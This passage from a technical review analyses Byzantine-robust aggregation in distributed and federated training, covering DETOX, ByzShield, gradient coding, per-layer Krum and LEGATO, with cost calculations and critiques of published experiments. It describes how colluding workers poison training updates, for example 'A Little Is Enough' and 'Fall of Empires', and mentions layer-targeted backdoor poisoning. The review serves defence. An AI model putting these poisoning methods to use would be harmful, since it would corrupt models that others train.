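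Adding two workers to each group multiplies the second factor by 4β, which is 0.4 if a tenth of the workers are Byzantine. So the number of bad votes falls exponentially as r grows, while the total number of votes falls only as 1/r. Rajput and colleagues prove a bound of the same form. The table gives the expected numbers for 10,000 workers.

| Copies r | Votes | Bad votes, 10% Byzantine | Bad votes, 20% Byzantine |
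|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 93 | 347 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 17 | 116 |
| 7 | 1,428 | 3.9 | 48 |
| 9 | 1,111 | 1.0 | 22 |
| 11 | 909 | 0.27 | 11 |

To leave only about one bad vote, the second factor has to shrink to roughly 1/f, so r has to grow with the logarithm of f. Rajput and colleagues prove that if β is small enough and r is at least 3 + 2 log₂ f, at most 1 + 2 log(1/δ) bad votes remain with probability 1−δ, however many workers there are. For 1,000 Byzantine workers, this means 23 copies. The table shows that nine copies are enough in practice when Byzantine workers make up a tenth of the total.

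### Less work for the server, more for the workers

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy note that a standard voting algorithm finds a majority in two passes over a group's vectors. For 10,000 workers and nine copies, voting takes about 20,000d operations. Averaging the 1,111 votes in 33 groups and running Krum across the averages adds about 2,200d. Flat Krum takes 4,500 times as many operations in total, and Krum at both levels with groups of 25 takes 18 times as many. The outer Krum tolerates 15 bad averages, and only one bad vote is expected when 10% of workers are Byzantine.

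Duplication could also reduce traffic, because the server needs only one copy of identical vectors. Each worker could first send a short cryptographic fingerprint of its gradient, and the server could then request the full vector from one worker in each majority. With a billion parameters and the 100-gigabit link assumed earlier, receiving 1,111 vectors takes 6 minutes, instead of 53 minutes for 10,000.

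Duplication multiplies each worker's computation by r if the batch stays the same size. Keeping each worker's load the same instead shrinks the batch by a factor of r, which makes the result noisier. Rajput and colleagues compare running times of order T + n²d for flat Krum and T log f + nd for DETOX, where T is the time a worker needs without duplication. They conclude that DETOX is faster for large n, assuming that T is proportional to d.

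That assumption leaves out how much data each worker processes. By the earlier rule of thumb for language models, r copies add 6(r−1)d operations per token at each worker, while the server saves about n²d. The total arithmetic falls only if the number of workers exceeds 6(r−1) times the number of tokens each would process without duplication. With three copies and 1,000 tokens, that requires more than 12,000 workers. In the training of Covenant-72B, three copies would lengthen the computing phase from 20 minutes to an hour to save a comparison that takes about 10 milliseconds. For large models, only a gain in robustness could therefore justify duplicating work.

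Rajput and colleagues analyse averaging within groups of votes, then combining the averages with a geometric median, coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean. With the geometric median, the error is of order σ√(log(1/δ)/b), where σ² is the variance of the gradient on a single example. Even without Byzantine workers, no rule can do better than order σ/√b, so the server keeps almost the full benefit of averaging over the batch.

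However, the theorem applies only to very large systems. It requires 128 ln(1/δ) groups of votes for the geometric median, or about 590 for δ = 1%. With five Byzantine workers, it also requires nine copies, and therefore at least 5,300 workers. Rajput and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants. According to Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, the theory also requires fewer than one worker in 40 to be Byzantine.

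### The 2019 experiment

Rajput and colleagues tested a much smaller system, with 45 workers and one server on machines rented from Amazon EC2. Five workers were Byzantine and r was 3, so each round had 15 votes. They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and VGG13-BN on CIFAR-100. Both datasets contain small colour photographs, sorted into 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100.

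In the strongest attack, "A Little Is Enough", the Byzantine workers pool their own gradients to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values at each coordinate. They all send the mean shifted by a chosen number of standard deviations, keeping the shift small enough to look like noise. The table gives test accuracy in per cent under this attack.

| Rule | ResNet-18, without duplication | ResNet-18, with DETOX | VGG13-BN, without duplication | VGG13-BN, with DETOX |
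|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 45.24 | 80.3 | 17.18 | 42.98 |
| Bulyan | 42.56 | 76.8 | 11.06 | 46.82 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.7 | 86.21 | 8.64 | 59.51 |

The most accurate version averaged the votes within each group and took the median of those averages. The theory covers this arrangement only when r is at least 7.6, and the r used was smaller. For Multi-Krum and Bulyan, Rajput and colleagues reversed the order, applying the robust rule within each group and averaging the results. This resisted attacks better than applying the same rule across groups, but the proof does not cover it.

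The vote probably removed most of the attack by itself. A random division of 45 workers into groups of three puts all five Byzantine workers in different groups about 60% of the time, and then every vote is correct. At most two votes can be wrong in any division. The comparison also favours DETOX, because its workers processed 96 images per round, while workers in the other systems processed only 32. With 96 different images per worker, the honest updates in the plain systems would have been less noisy, making malicious updates easier to distinguish from them.

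DETOX made each round up to three times as fast. Aggregation took much less time, and this saving outweighed the time added by the extra computation. Communication also became faster. Rajput and colleagues attribute this to workers finishing at more varied times and so competing less for the network.

Under a weaker attack, in which Byzantine workers reverse the direction of their gradients, DETOX reduced the total training time needed to reach a given accuracy. Training was about twice as fast for Multi-Krum and Bulyan, about five times as fast for the median on ResNet-18, and more than ten times as fast for the median on VGG13-BN. The median gained most, although its computation time already grew only linearly with the number of workers. At this scale, the speed-up therefore came largely from giving slow implementations fewer vectors to process, and it provides little evidence about the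 benefit of avoiding quadratic growth.

### Conditions for a reliable vote

The server must own the training data and decide which worker processes which part. This requirement rules out federated learning, and Rajput and colleagues call it the main limitation of DETOX.

Honest workers must also produce exactly the same vector. Computers round after each addition, so two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different sums. Workers that randomly crop or flip their images must also make the same random choices. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy ensured that honest results matched exactly in their system, and they suggest clustering nearly equal gradients where this is not possible. A Byzantine worker could then shift the vote, but only within the width of a cluster.

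As with any random grouping, attackers must not be able to influence the groups. In the example with nine copies, five Byzantine workers in a group decide its vote, one bad vote can spoil an average, and 16 spoiled averages exceed the outer Krum's limit. Attackers who can choose their groups therefore need only 80 of the 10,000 workers, or 0.8%. DETOX also draws the groups only once, so an unlucky draw affects the whole training run.

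### ByzShield: overlapping assignments

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy designed ByzShield for attackers who see how work is assigned before choosing which workers to control, and who may choose different workers each round. ByzShield splits the batch into more parts and gives each worker several of them, so that any two workers have little work in common.

With 15 workers and three copies of each part, for example, the server arranges 25 parts in a 5 × 5 grid. Each worker has a multiplier a (1, 2 or 3) and a remainder z (0 to 4), and processes the five parts whose row i and column j give a·i + j a remainder of z when divided by 5. Two workers share no parts if they have the same multiplier, and one part if their multipliers differ, because their two equations then have a single solution. Two Byzantine workers can therefore corrupt at most one of the 25 votes, or 4%, whereas in DETOX two workers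 in the same group control a fifth of the batch.

With 25 workers and five copies of each part, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy used a related assignment based on expander graphs, in which any small set of workers covers many different parts. They tried every possible set of Byzantine workers, and the table gives the largest percentage of gradients that any set could corrupt.

| Byzantine workers out of 25 | No duplication | DETOX groups | ByzShield |
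|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 20 | 4 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| 7 | 28 | 40 | 20 |
| 9 | 36 | 60 | 36 |
| 10 | 40 | 60 | 48 |
| 12 | 48 | 80 | 68 |

Against such attackers, DETOX is never better than having no duplication in these cases, and ByzShield helps only with fewer than nine Byzantine workers. The proven upper bound on ByzShield's share of bad votes can be written as

2rβ² / (1 + (r−1)β)

This bound is smaller than β, the share without duplication, only if β is below 1/(r+1). For a fixed β, the bound rises slightly with r, so extra copies do not give the exponential improvement they give with random groups.

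In tests with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ByzShield was on average about 20% more accurate than the other methods under the strongest attacks. When nine Byzantine workers reversed their gradients, DETOX with a median did no better than guessing, while ByzShield reached a relatively high accuracy. Multi-Krum without duplication did better than ByzShield in that test.

ByzShield was also slow, taking 10.81 hours for full training, compared with 4 hours for DETOX and 3.14 hours for the plain median. This was partly because each worker sends a separate gradient for every part it processes. With the grid construction, each worker processes n/r parts, so the server receives n²/r vectors per round and its work again grows with the square of n. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy give the cost of voting as O(nd), which overlooks the number of vectors per worker. With nine copies of each part, about 10,000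 workers would send 11 million vectors per round. For a model with a billion parameters, the server would take 41 days to receive them.

### Gradient coding with fewer copies

Some systems aim to recover the exact gradient the server would have without an attack. DRACO (2018) needs at least 2f+1 copies of every computation to do this with f Byzantine workers, because honest workers must outnumber the Byzantine ones even if all f process the same part. With 20 Byzantine workers, that is at least 41 copies.

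DRACO is a form of gradient coding, in which each worker sends a weighted sum of the gradients on several chunks of data. *Binary Cyclic Gradient Coding* (2026) gives the general condition for recovering the total gradient. If each row of a matrix B contains one worker's weights, the server needs coefficients a for the workers that replied such that aB = (1, …, 1), so that every chunk counts exactly once. Gradient coding was originally meant to cope with slow workers. Byzantine workers are harder to handle because the server does not know which replies to leave out.

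The server needs fewer copies of each task if it computes some tasks itself. Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations*, give each task to f+u workers, where u is between 1 and f. At least u of these workers are honest, so the server can reject any answer that fewer than u of them support. If several answers remain, the server computes the task itself, which exposes at least u Byzantine workers, so it does this at most f/u times. With 20 Byzantine workers and u = 5, each task needs 25 copies and the server computes at most four tasks. Rajesh and colleagues prove that, when there are far more tasks than workers, no protocol can guarantee fewer server computations. But each task still needs more than f copies, so 1,000 Byzantine workers would require more than 1,000.

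Two other recent methods give up exact recovery and use duplication to make honest updates more alike. In LAD, which Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, introduced, the data consist of n subsets and every worker holds all of them. In each round a worker computes the gradients on c of the subsets and sends their average. Because the server assigns the subsets at random, the variance caused by differences between them falls by a factor of

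c(n−1) / (n−c)

With 100 workers and c = 20, the variance is about 25 times smaller, as it would be after averaging in groups of 25. But each Byzantine worker still corrupts only one of the 100 inputs, whereas with grouping it would corrupt a whole group's average. LAD requires 20 times the computation at every worker and doesn't reduce the server's work, because the robust rule still has to process all n vectors.

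In a linear regression test where 20 of 100 workers were Byzantine, LAD with c = 20 nearly matched DRACO's result with about half the computation. LAD also has a version that compresses the updates, which DRACO does not allow.

Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025), in *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, use the same principle but give each worker only part of the data. In their regression test, 100 workers shared 1,000 subsets and ten workers were Byzantine. With 40 subsets per worker, or four copies of each, training went almost as well as without an attack. They say exact recovery needs at least 110 subsets per worker, or 11 copies. In a test on handwritten digits, a fifth of the workers were Byzantine and each subset contained only one digit. The coordinate-wise median did worse than plain averaging without duplication, but with ten copies of each subset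 it did better than all the alternatives they tested.

Both methods were tested only against attackers that reverse the sign of their updates. In the 2019 experiment, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and the median withstood that kind of attack without duplication, but failed against colluding attackers whose updates stayed close to the honest ones.

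## Aggregating each layer separately

Grouped aggregation leaves most pairs of workers uncompared. Per-layer aggregation still compares all n workers, but the server splits their updates by neural network layer and applies the aggregation rule to each layer's parameters separately. The usual reason is robustness rather than speed, because a single distance over the whole update can hide a large change to a few parameters.

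### The √d leeway

Suppose honest updates vary independently around their mean, with standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates. The squared distance between two honest updates then averages 2dσ². A Byzantine worker that knows the mean can send it with one coordinate changed by t. The squared distance from this update to an honest one averages dσ² + t², because only the honest update contributes noise. If t is below √d·σ, the Byzantine update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so Krum tends to prefer it. With a billion parameters, the attacker can move one parameter by about 31,600 standard deviations.

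El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault drew attention to this weakness in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), the paper that introduced Bulyan. They argued that convergence is not enough in high dimension, because an attacker can use the leeway to steer training towards a poor local minimum. In their 2019 paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define strong Byzantine resilience, which requires convergence and also that each coordinate of the output lie, on average, within a distance of order 1/√d of the same coordinate in some honest update. Bulyan's second stage works coordinate by coordinate to achieve this.

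They also argue that weaker guarantees can be enough against attackers with ordinary resources. To find the most harmful vector that the rule still accepts, an attacker has to collect all the honest updates and solve a large regression problem. They estimate that this takes 10²⁰ operations per round for 100 workers and a billion parameters, or 28 hours at 10¹⁵ operations per second. But an attacker does not need that vector. "A Little Is Enough", the attack in the DETOX experiment, needs only the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate. It also spreads its change across all coordinates instead of concentrating it in one. Shifting each of the d coordinates by σ adds dσ² to the squared distance, as much as shifting one coordinate by √d·σ.

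Aggregating each layer separately limits how much of the change an attacker can concentrate in one parameter. In a layer with m parameters, the most an attacker can shift a single parameter falls from √d·σ to √m·σ. The next table shows this for a small classifier of handwritten digits that Varma, Zhou and colleagues used in *LEGATO* (2021). The classifier has two convolutional layers, which apply the same few parameters across the whole image, and two dense layers, which have a separate parameter for every connection.

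| Layer | Parameters | Share of all parameters | Leeway with flat Krum | Leeway with per-layer Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 320 | 0.03% | 1,095σ | 18σ |
| Second convolutional | 18,496 | 1.5% | 1,095σ | 136σ |
| First dense | 1,179,776 | 98.3% | 1,095σ | 1,086σ |
| Second dense | 1,290 | 0.1% | 1,095σ | 36σ |

Aggregating each layer separately greatly reduces the leeway in small layers, but barely changes it in the largest one. In a model with k equal layers, the leeway in each layer falls by a factor of √k, so 100 equal layers with a billion parameters in total still leave 3,162 standard deviations. Splitting by layer doesn't help against a shift of σ in every coordinate, because such an update is as close to the honest ones in each layer as it is overall.

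The table also shows how a large layer can outweigh the small ones. If all coordinates vary equally, 98.3% of the squared distance between two updates comes from the first dense layer, so flat Krum chooses a worker almost entirely by that layer. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues give this imbalance as a reason for aggregating by layer in *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (2025). In their network, the first dense layer has 1.6 million parameters and the first convolutional layer has about 600. A layer's influence depends on its total variance rather than its size, so a small layer with highly variable gradients can have more influence than its parameter count suggests.

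### The rule and its cost

For a model with k layers, the procedure is:

1. The server cuts each update into k blocks, one per layer, with m₁, …, m_k parameters.
2. For each layer, it applies the aggregation rule to the n blocks belonging to that layer.
3. It joins the k results into one vector of d numbers.

Computing the distances for layer l takes about n²m_l operations. The layer sizes add up to d, so the total is n²d, the same as for flat Krum. The server also has to sort distances and find a winner once for each of the k layers instead of just once, which takes about kn² log n steps. With 1,000 workers and 100 layers, this is about 1,000n² steps, which is negligible compared with n²d for a model with millions of parameters.

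Traffic does not change either, because every worker still sends every parameter. Peak memory falls if the workers send their layers in the same order, because the server can then aggregate one layer, keep the result and discard the n workers' copies before the next layer arrives. It needs room for n copies of the largest layer instead of n copies of the model. For 1,000 workers and a billion parameters in 100 equal layers, this reduces storage from 4 TB to 40 GB. In the digit classifier it saves less than 2%, because one layer holds nearly all the parameters.

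Different machines can also handle different layers at the same time, without needing to exchange anything until they join the results. However, the job still takes as long as its largest layer. In the digit classifier, four machines would finish only 1.7% sooner than one. If each machine took a quarter of the coordinates instead, they would finish in about a quarter of the time one machine needs.

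If workers send plain gradients, the server can aggregate the later layers while the workers are still computing gradients for the earlier ones, because backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, starts from the last layer. This advantage mostly disappears in federated learning, where workers usually train for many steps and send the total change at the end.

### Splitting the distances without splitting the choice

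The server can save memory by working one layer at a time and still make the same choice as flat Krum, because squared distances add up across layers, just as they do across slices of coordinates. It computes a distance matrix for each layer, adds the matrices and runs Krum once on the sum. Computing distances by layer therefore doesn't affect robustness unless the server also makes a separate choice in each layer.

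In the following example, five workers send updates with two layers of one parameter each. One worker is Byzantine, so each score covers the two nearest neighbours.

| Worker | Layer A | Layer B | Score in A | Score in B | Score on the summed distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 13 | 0.02 | 13.90 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.13 | 5.40 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.05 | 5.68 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.0 | 25 | 0.05 | 26.04 |
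| Byzantine | 5 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Flat Krum returns the Byzantine update (5, 1.0). Its value in layer B is 5.6 standard deviations above the honest mean of 0.175, but the honest workers differ so much in layer A that this hardly affects the total distance. Per-layer Krum takes the Byzantine value in layer A, where it is close to the honest mean of 5.25, and worker 1's value in layer B. It outputs (5, 0.1), which no worker sent.

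As with slices, a server that waits until the end to choose one worker has already discarded that worker's blocks, so the worker must send its update again. If the server chooses separately in each layer, it still has the chosen block in memory.

| Method, for 1,000 workers and 100 equal layers of 10 million parameters | Operations for the distances | Peak storage for updates | Second transmission | Same choice as flat Krum |
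|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Krum on whole updates | 10¹⁵ | 4 TB | no | yes |
| Distances by layer, one choice | 10¹⁵ | 40 GB | one update | yes |
| Distances and choice by layer | 10¹⁵ | 40 GB | no | no |

Because the distance matrices add up, the server can also weight them. If it divides each layer's matrix by a typical distance in that layer before adding, every layer has roughly equal influence, and the output is still one worker's whole update. The median over all pairs can serve as the typical distance when few workers are Byzantine. If a fifth are Byzantine, 64% of pairs contain only honest workers, so attackers cannot push the median above the largest distance between two honest workers. García-Márquez and colleagues did not test this option, but its effect can be calculated from the guarantee below.

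### Robustness within each layer

Per-layer aggregation keeps (f, κ)-robustness with the same coefficient. Allouah and colleagues prove this for the extreme case in which every coordinate is a layer of its own, and the same sum works for layers of any size. Take any set S of n−f workers, and let F_l be the result in layer l. If the rule is (f, κ)-robust in each layer, then

‖F − x̄_S‖² = Σ_l ‖F_l − x̄_{S,l}‖² ≤ Σ_l κ · (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖x_{i,l} − x̄_{S,l}‖² = κ · (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

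The first and last steps need only that squared lengths add up across layers. The middle step can apply the guarantee to the same set S in each layer because the guarantee holds for every set of that size. Krum's proven κ depends on n and f but not on the number of parameters, so it is the same in every layer.

Per-layer aggregation also doesn't reduce the number of attackers that can be tolerated. All n workers take part in the choice for every layer, so the limit remains n ≥ 2f+3. In grouped aggregation, attackers can control a group's result because the group contains only s workers. Bulyan reduces attackers' leeway more than per-layer aggregation does, but requires n ≥ 4f+3.

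The per-layer rule limits the error in each layer to κ times the spread in that layer, an advantage that the sum does not show. Flat Krum's guarantee limits only the total error, all of which could fall in one layer. In the digit classifier, if all coordinates vary equally, the total spread is 3,750 times the spread of the first convolutional layer, so flat Krum permits 3,750 times as much squared error in that layer as per-layer Krum does.

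Weighted distances come close to this without mixing workers. If the server could divide each layer's squared distances by exactly the honest spread in that layer, Krum's guarantee would apply to the rescaled updates, whose total spread is k. The squared error in any layer would be at most κk times that layer's spread. For the digit classifier, this bound on the first convolutional layer's error is four times the per-layer rule's, rather than 3,750 times. If the server's estimate of the spread is wrong by some factor, the bound weakens accordingly.

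### The angle in (α, f)-resilience

García-Márquez and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the per-layer version of Krum or Bulyan can have a better bound on the angle α. Their Proposition 1 shows that applying an (α, f)-Byzantine resilient rule to each layer gives a resilient rule. The argument for the direction of the output is again a sum. If g_l is the true gradient in layer l and α_l is the angle for that layer,

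⟨E[F], g⟩ = Σ_l ⟨E[F_l], g_l⟩ ≥ Σ_l (1 − sin α_l) ‖g_l‖² ≥ (1 − max_l sin α_l) ‖g‖²

This is correct if the rule is resilient in every layer, which is an extra requirement for Krum. Let V be the variance of an honest update, summed over all coordinates. The 2017 theorem gives sin α = η√V/‖g‖, which is below 1 exactly when the variance condition η²V < ‖g‖² holds. In the formula from Guerraoui and colleagues, η depends only on n and f for both Krum and Bulyan, so it has the same value in every layer. The proposition therefore requires η²V_l < ‖g_l‖² in each layer separately, where V_l is the variance of that layer's block. A layer that has finished learning has a true gradient near zero, so it fails this condition even if the whole update easily satisfies it.

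The paper reasons that sin α is proportional to the square root of the dimension, so that smaller layers must have smaller angles. But the true gradient of a layer is also shorter than the whole gradient. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, takes both into account. Let p_l = ‖g_l‖²/‖g‖² be the share of the squared gradient that lies in layer l. These shares add up to 1, and

sin² α = η²V/‖g‖² = Σ_l p_l · η²V_l/‖g_l‖² = Σ_l p_l sin² α_l

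The flat value is a weighted average of the layers' values. The largest layer value is at least this average, so the angle in Proposition 1 is never better than flat Krum's. The two angles are equal only if every layer has the same ratio of variance to squared gradient length. Otherwise the angle in Proposition 1 is worse, whatever the layer sizes.

For example, with 10 workers, two of them Byzantine, η² is 36. Suppose layer A has a squared gradient length of 90 and a variance of 0.5, and layer B has 10 and 0.2. The angles are 27° in layer A and 58° in layer B, so the proposition gives 58° for the whole output, while the bound for flat Krum is 30°. If the variance in layer B rises to 0.5, the proposition no longer applies, but flat Krum still has a bound of 37°.

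These poor values come from replacing every layer's angle with the largest one, and a more careful argument avoids the loss. The proof for Krum first shows that the expected output lies within η√V of the true gradient, and this holds whether or not the variance condition does. Applied to each layer, it gives

‖E[F] − g‖² ≤ Σ_l η²V_l = η²V

so per-layer Krum satisfies the direction requirement under exactly the same condition as flat Krum, with no requirement on individual layers. If one keeps the weighted average Σ p_l sin α_l instead of the maximum, the bound is even slightly better than the flat one whenever the layers' ratios differ, because the average of several numbers is never above the root of their average square. In the example it is 29° instead of 30°. García-Márquez and colleagues are therefore right that the bound can improve, but the improvement does not follow from the maximum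 they use or from the smaller dimension, and in this example it is tiny.

The second half of their proof, on the moments of the output, bounds E‖F‖ʳ by the sum of the layers' r-th moments, which is true for r = 2 but not for r = 3 or 4. Multiplying the sum by the constant k^(r/2−1) corrects this small error, and the definition allows such a factor.

### Combining layers from different workers

Flat Krum moves the model in a direction that one worker computed, whereas per-layer Krum can take each layer from a different worker. For a small step this does little harm, because the change in the model's error is approximately the sum of the layers' separate contributions. It is riskier in federated learning, where each worker trains for many steps and its layers adapt to one another. One worker's first layer may produce features that another worker's second layer cannot use well. The (f, κ) inequality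 does not capture this risk, since it bounds only the distance from the honest mean.

More choices also create more opportunities to select a Byzantine block. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of winning each choice. Flat Krum then returns a Byzantine update in 20% of rounds. With eight layers and independent choices, at least one layer comes from a Byzantine worker in 83% of rounds. On average, a fifth of the layers are Byzantine either way, but choosing per layer spreads the harm over more rounds. Whether that is better depends on whether one bad layer is enough to spoil the model.

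Choosing separately in each layer also discards evidence that accumulates across layers. If a Byzantine update is slightly too far from the others in every layer, the excess adds up in the total, while independent random variation between layers partly cancels. Suppose each layer's excess equals one standard deviation of an honest worker's score and there are 100 layers. The total excess is then ten standard deviations of the total score, and flat Krum almost certainly rejects the update. In a single layer, however, the Byzantine block has a lower score than a given honest block about a quarter of the time, so per-layer Krum can select it in some layers.

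When a change is instead confined to a small layer, per-layer Krum judges it against that layer's own spread. This is not a complete defence, since *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) reports that a per-layer version of Multi-Krum did not effectively filter out poisoning aimed at a few layers.

### The experiments of 2025

García-Márquez and colleagues tested per-layer aggregation together with a second change, replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance. The cosine distance between two updates is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so it ignores their lengths. To keep very long updates from being selected, the server first shortens any update longer than the median length to that length.

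They trained image classifiers on six divisions of four datasets. The datasets were CIFAR-10 (colour photographs), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), handwritten digits from EMNIST, and CelebA-S (celebrity portraits, classified by whether the person is smiling). In most cases they divided the images evenly among 200 workers. In the uneven version of EMNIST, each worker held one writer's digits, and in the uneven version of CelebA-S, each of about 1,800 workers held one celebrity's photographs. Workers made ten training passes over their data in each round. For CIFAR-10 and CelebA-S the model was EfficientNet-B0, which had already been trained on other images and has its parameters spread over many layers. For the other datasets they used the small network with the very large dense layer.

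The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the last ten rounds. Each cell lists accuracy without an attack first, then accuracy under attack.

| Data | Krum | Per-layer Krum | Krum with cosine distance and clipping | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.4 / 83.6 | 86.5 / 86.0 | 83.6 / 83.8 | 87.1 / 84.6 |
| CelebA-S, even | 91.3 / 91.4 | 92.0 / 91.7 | 91.2 / 91.1 | 91.7 / 92.0 |
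| CelebA-S, uneven | 72.4 / 72.3 | 71.2 / 84.1 | 87.0 / 85.7 | 88.5 / 88.7 |
| EMNIST, even | 98.4 / 98.2 | 98.7 / 98.7 | 98.9 / 98.9 | 98.9 / 98.8 |
| EMNIST, uneven | 89.9 / 90.3 | 92.3 / 92.7 | 93.6 / 93.2 | 93.5 / 93.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2 / 84.9 | 87.0 / 86.5 | 87.8 / 87.4 | 87.9 / 87.0 |

The paper's headline result is a 16-percentage-point improvement in accuracy on the uneven CelebA-S data without an attack. Cosine distance and clipping account for nearly all of it. Together, without splitting by layer, they raise accuracy from 72.4% to 87.0%, while splitting by layer alone lowers it to 71.2%. The experiments do not test cosine distance and clipping separately, so either could be responsible.

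They also tested two other rules. The rule they call Bulyan averages the five updates with the lowest Krum scores and has no coordinate-wise stage, so it is Multi-Krum with m = 5. Their GeoMed returns the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this rule fails against two Byzantine workers. The next table shows the effect of splitting by layer alone, in percentage points, again without and with the attack.

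| Data | Krum | Multi-Krum, m = 5 | Smallest sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +2.1 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.1 | +4.0 / +2.7 |
| CelebA-S, even | +0.7 / +0.3 | +0.2 / +0.1 | +0.5 / +0.5 |
| CelebA-S, uneven | −1.2 / +11.8 | −2.1 / −7.2 | −1.8 / −7.1 |
| EMNIST, even | +0.3 / +0.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | +0.3 / +0.3 |
| EMNIST, uneven | +2.4 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.3 | +4.0 / +3.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | +1.8 / +1.6 | −0.1 / +0.1 | +1.4 / +1.6 |

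Aggregating each layer separately usually gains a few points for rules that return a single update, but almost nothing for Multi-Krum. García-Márquez and colleagues attribute the gain to the imbalance between layers. A simpler explanation is that a model assembled from several workers' layers draws on more data than one worker's model does, and Multi-Krum already has this benefit because it averages five updates. The paper suggests something similar for Multi-Krum. The difference in overfitting also fits this explanation. On the uneven EMNIST data, flat Krum's test loss rose from a minimum of 0.76 to 1.73 by the end of training, while per-layer Krum's ended at 0.68.

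On the uneven CelebA-S data, splitting by layer reduced accuracy in five of six comparisons. The exception, the increase of 11.8 points under attack, is hard to trust because it made per-layer Krum 13 points more accurate with attackers than without them. The paper gives single values without error bars, and differences of this size probably reflect variation between runs. The losses are consistent with the risk of joining layers from workers with different data, but the uneven EMNIST data do not show the same effect.

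These experiments provide little evidence about robustness, because the attack barely affected flat Krum. Its accuracy changed by less than one point on every dataset, which left hardly any damage for a better rule to prevent. In this attack, called label flipping, Byzantine workers give random labels to some of their training images, which makes their updates close to random. The paper does not state how many workers did so. García-Márquez and colleagues cite "A Little Is Enough" as a reason to distrust Krum in high dimension, but they did not test its attack, which shifts every coordinate slightly. Splitting by layer gives no protection against such a shift.

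The theoretical case for cosine distance is also incomplete. García-Márquez and colleagues conclude that the modified rule remains (α, f)-Byzantine resilient. For two updates of equal length r, the squared Euclidean distance is 2r²(1 − cos θ), so both distances rank updates identically. But clipping doesn't make the lengths equal, because it shortens only the long updates. A Byzantine worker can send the honest mean multiplied by a tiny number and still get an excellent cosine score. If the server selects this update, training stops, and the output lacks the minimum component along the true gradient that resilience requires. Krum with Euclidean distance would reject the update if the honest ones agreed closely. Scaling every update to the median length would make the two rankings the same again.

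### LEGATO

LEGATO, which Varma and colleagues introduced in 2021, also treats layers differently but never compares workers with one another. It uses the past instead. The server keeps a log of all updates from the last h rounds, and combines each worker's current gradient with that worker's earlier ones. It relies more on earlier gradients in layers that fluctuate strongly from round to round:

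1. For each layer and each logged round, the server computes the norm of all the workers' gradients in that layer together, and divides it by the sum of the lengths of the workers' whole gradients.
2. It measures how much this number varies over the logged rounds. The weight w_l of layer l is the reciprocal of the standard deviation, normalised across the layers.
3. In each layer, it replaces a worker's gradient with w_l times the current gradient plus 1 − w_l times the average of that worker's earlier gradients in the log.
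4. It averages the results over all workers.

The time grows only linearly with the number of workers. Varma and colleagues give it as O(dn + d), treating h as a constant, and give the memory as O(dnh). For 1,000 workers and a billion parameters, their ten-round log takes 40 TB, ten times as much memory as flat Krum needs.

Most of that storage is unnecessary. Because every worker's gradient gets the same weights, the final average in each layer is simply w_l times the current round's plain average plus 1 − w_l times the mean of the earlier plain averages. The server can store one average per round, which takes 40 GB for ten rounds, together with the length of each worker's gradient in each layer. (This assumes that the norm in step 1 is the root of the sum of all squared entries.)

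The same simplification shows that LEGATO offers little protection in the worst case. Its output is a mixture of plain averages, and a single Byzantine worker can move a plain average anywhere. Because the weights are normalised, they cannot all be close to zero, so at least one layer follows the current average substantially. No finite κ can therefore bound LEGATO's error. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that LEGATO is vulnerable to extreme outliers because it rejects nothing, but they consider these less worrying because they are so obvious.

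The idea came from a pilot study with ten workers, two of which sent random noise with a standard deviation of 200. The norms for the 32 biases of the first convolutional layer varied far more between rounds than those for the weights of the first dense layer. Varma and colleagues concluded that attacks exploit layers that are already unstable. They also report that the biases had the larger norms under attack, which does not match their formula, because noise of equal strength in every coordinate would give the dense weights a norm 192 times as large as that of the biases.

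In the main experiments, 25 workers trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The first attack, "Fall of Empires", was designed to defeat Krum and the coordinate-wise median. Eleven workers each sent the honest mean multiplied by −0.001. These identical updates formed a tight cluster near zero, and Krum selected one of them. LEGATO and plain averaging were both largely unaffected. The attack only shrinks the average to 56% of the honest mean, so withstanding it is not evidence of robustness.

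In the second attack, four of the 25 workers sent random noise. Each worker held images of only one digit. When the noise had a standard deviation of 20, LEGATO was much more accurate than Krum and the median, which did poorly on such data even without an attack. At a standard deviation of 100, LEGATO was still more accurate than Krum, but only slightly more accurate than the median after 175 rounds. Its lead over plain averaging was larger in a network with eight convolutional layers than in one with two.

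Averaging over time works best against independent noise. Averaging over ten rounds reduces the noise's standard deviation by up to a factor of 3.2, but it does not shrink a harmful vector that a Byzantine worker repeats in every round. A longer log removes more noise but slows learning. Under the stronger noise, a log of five rounds behaved much like plain averaging, while with a log of 30 rounds training converged very slowly and sometimes oscillated.

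## Shorter vectors and rules of linear cost

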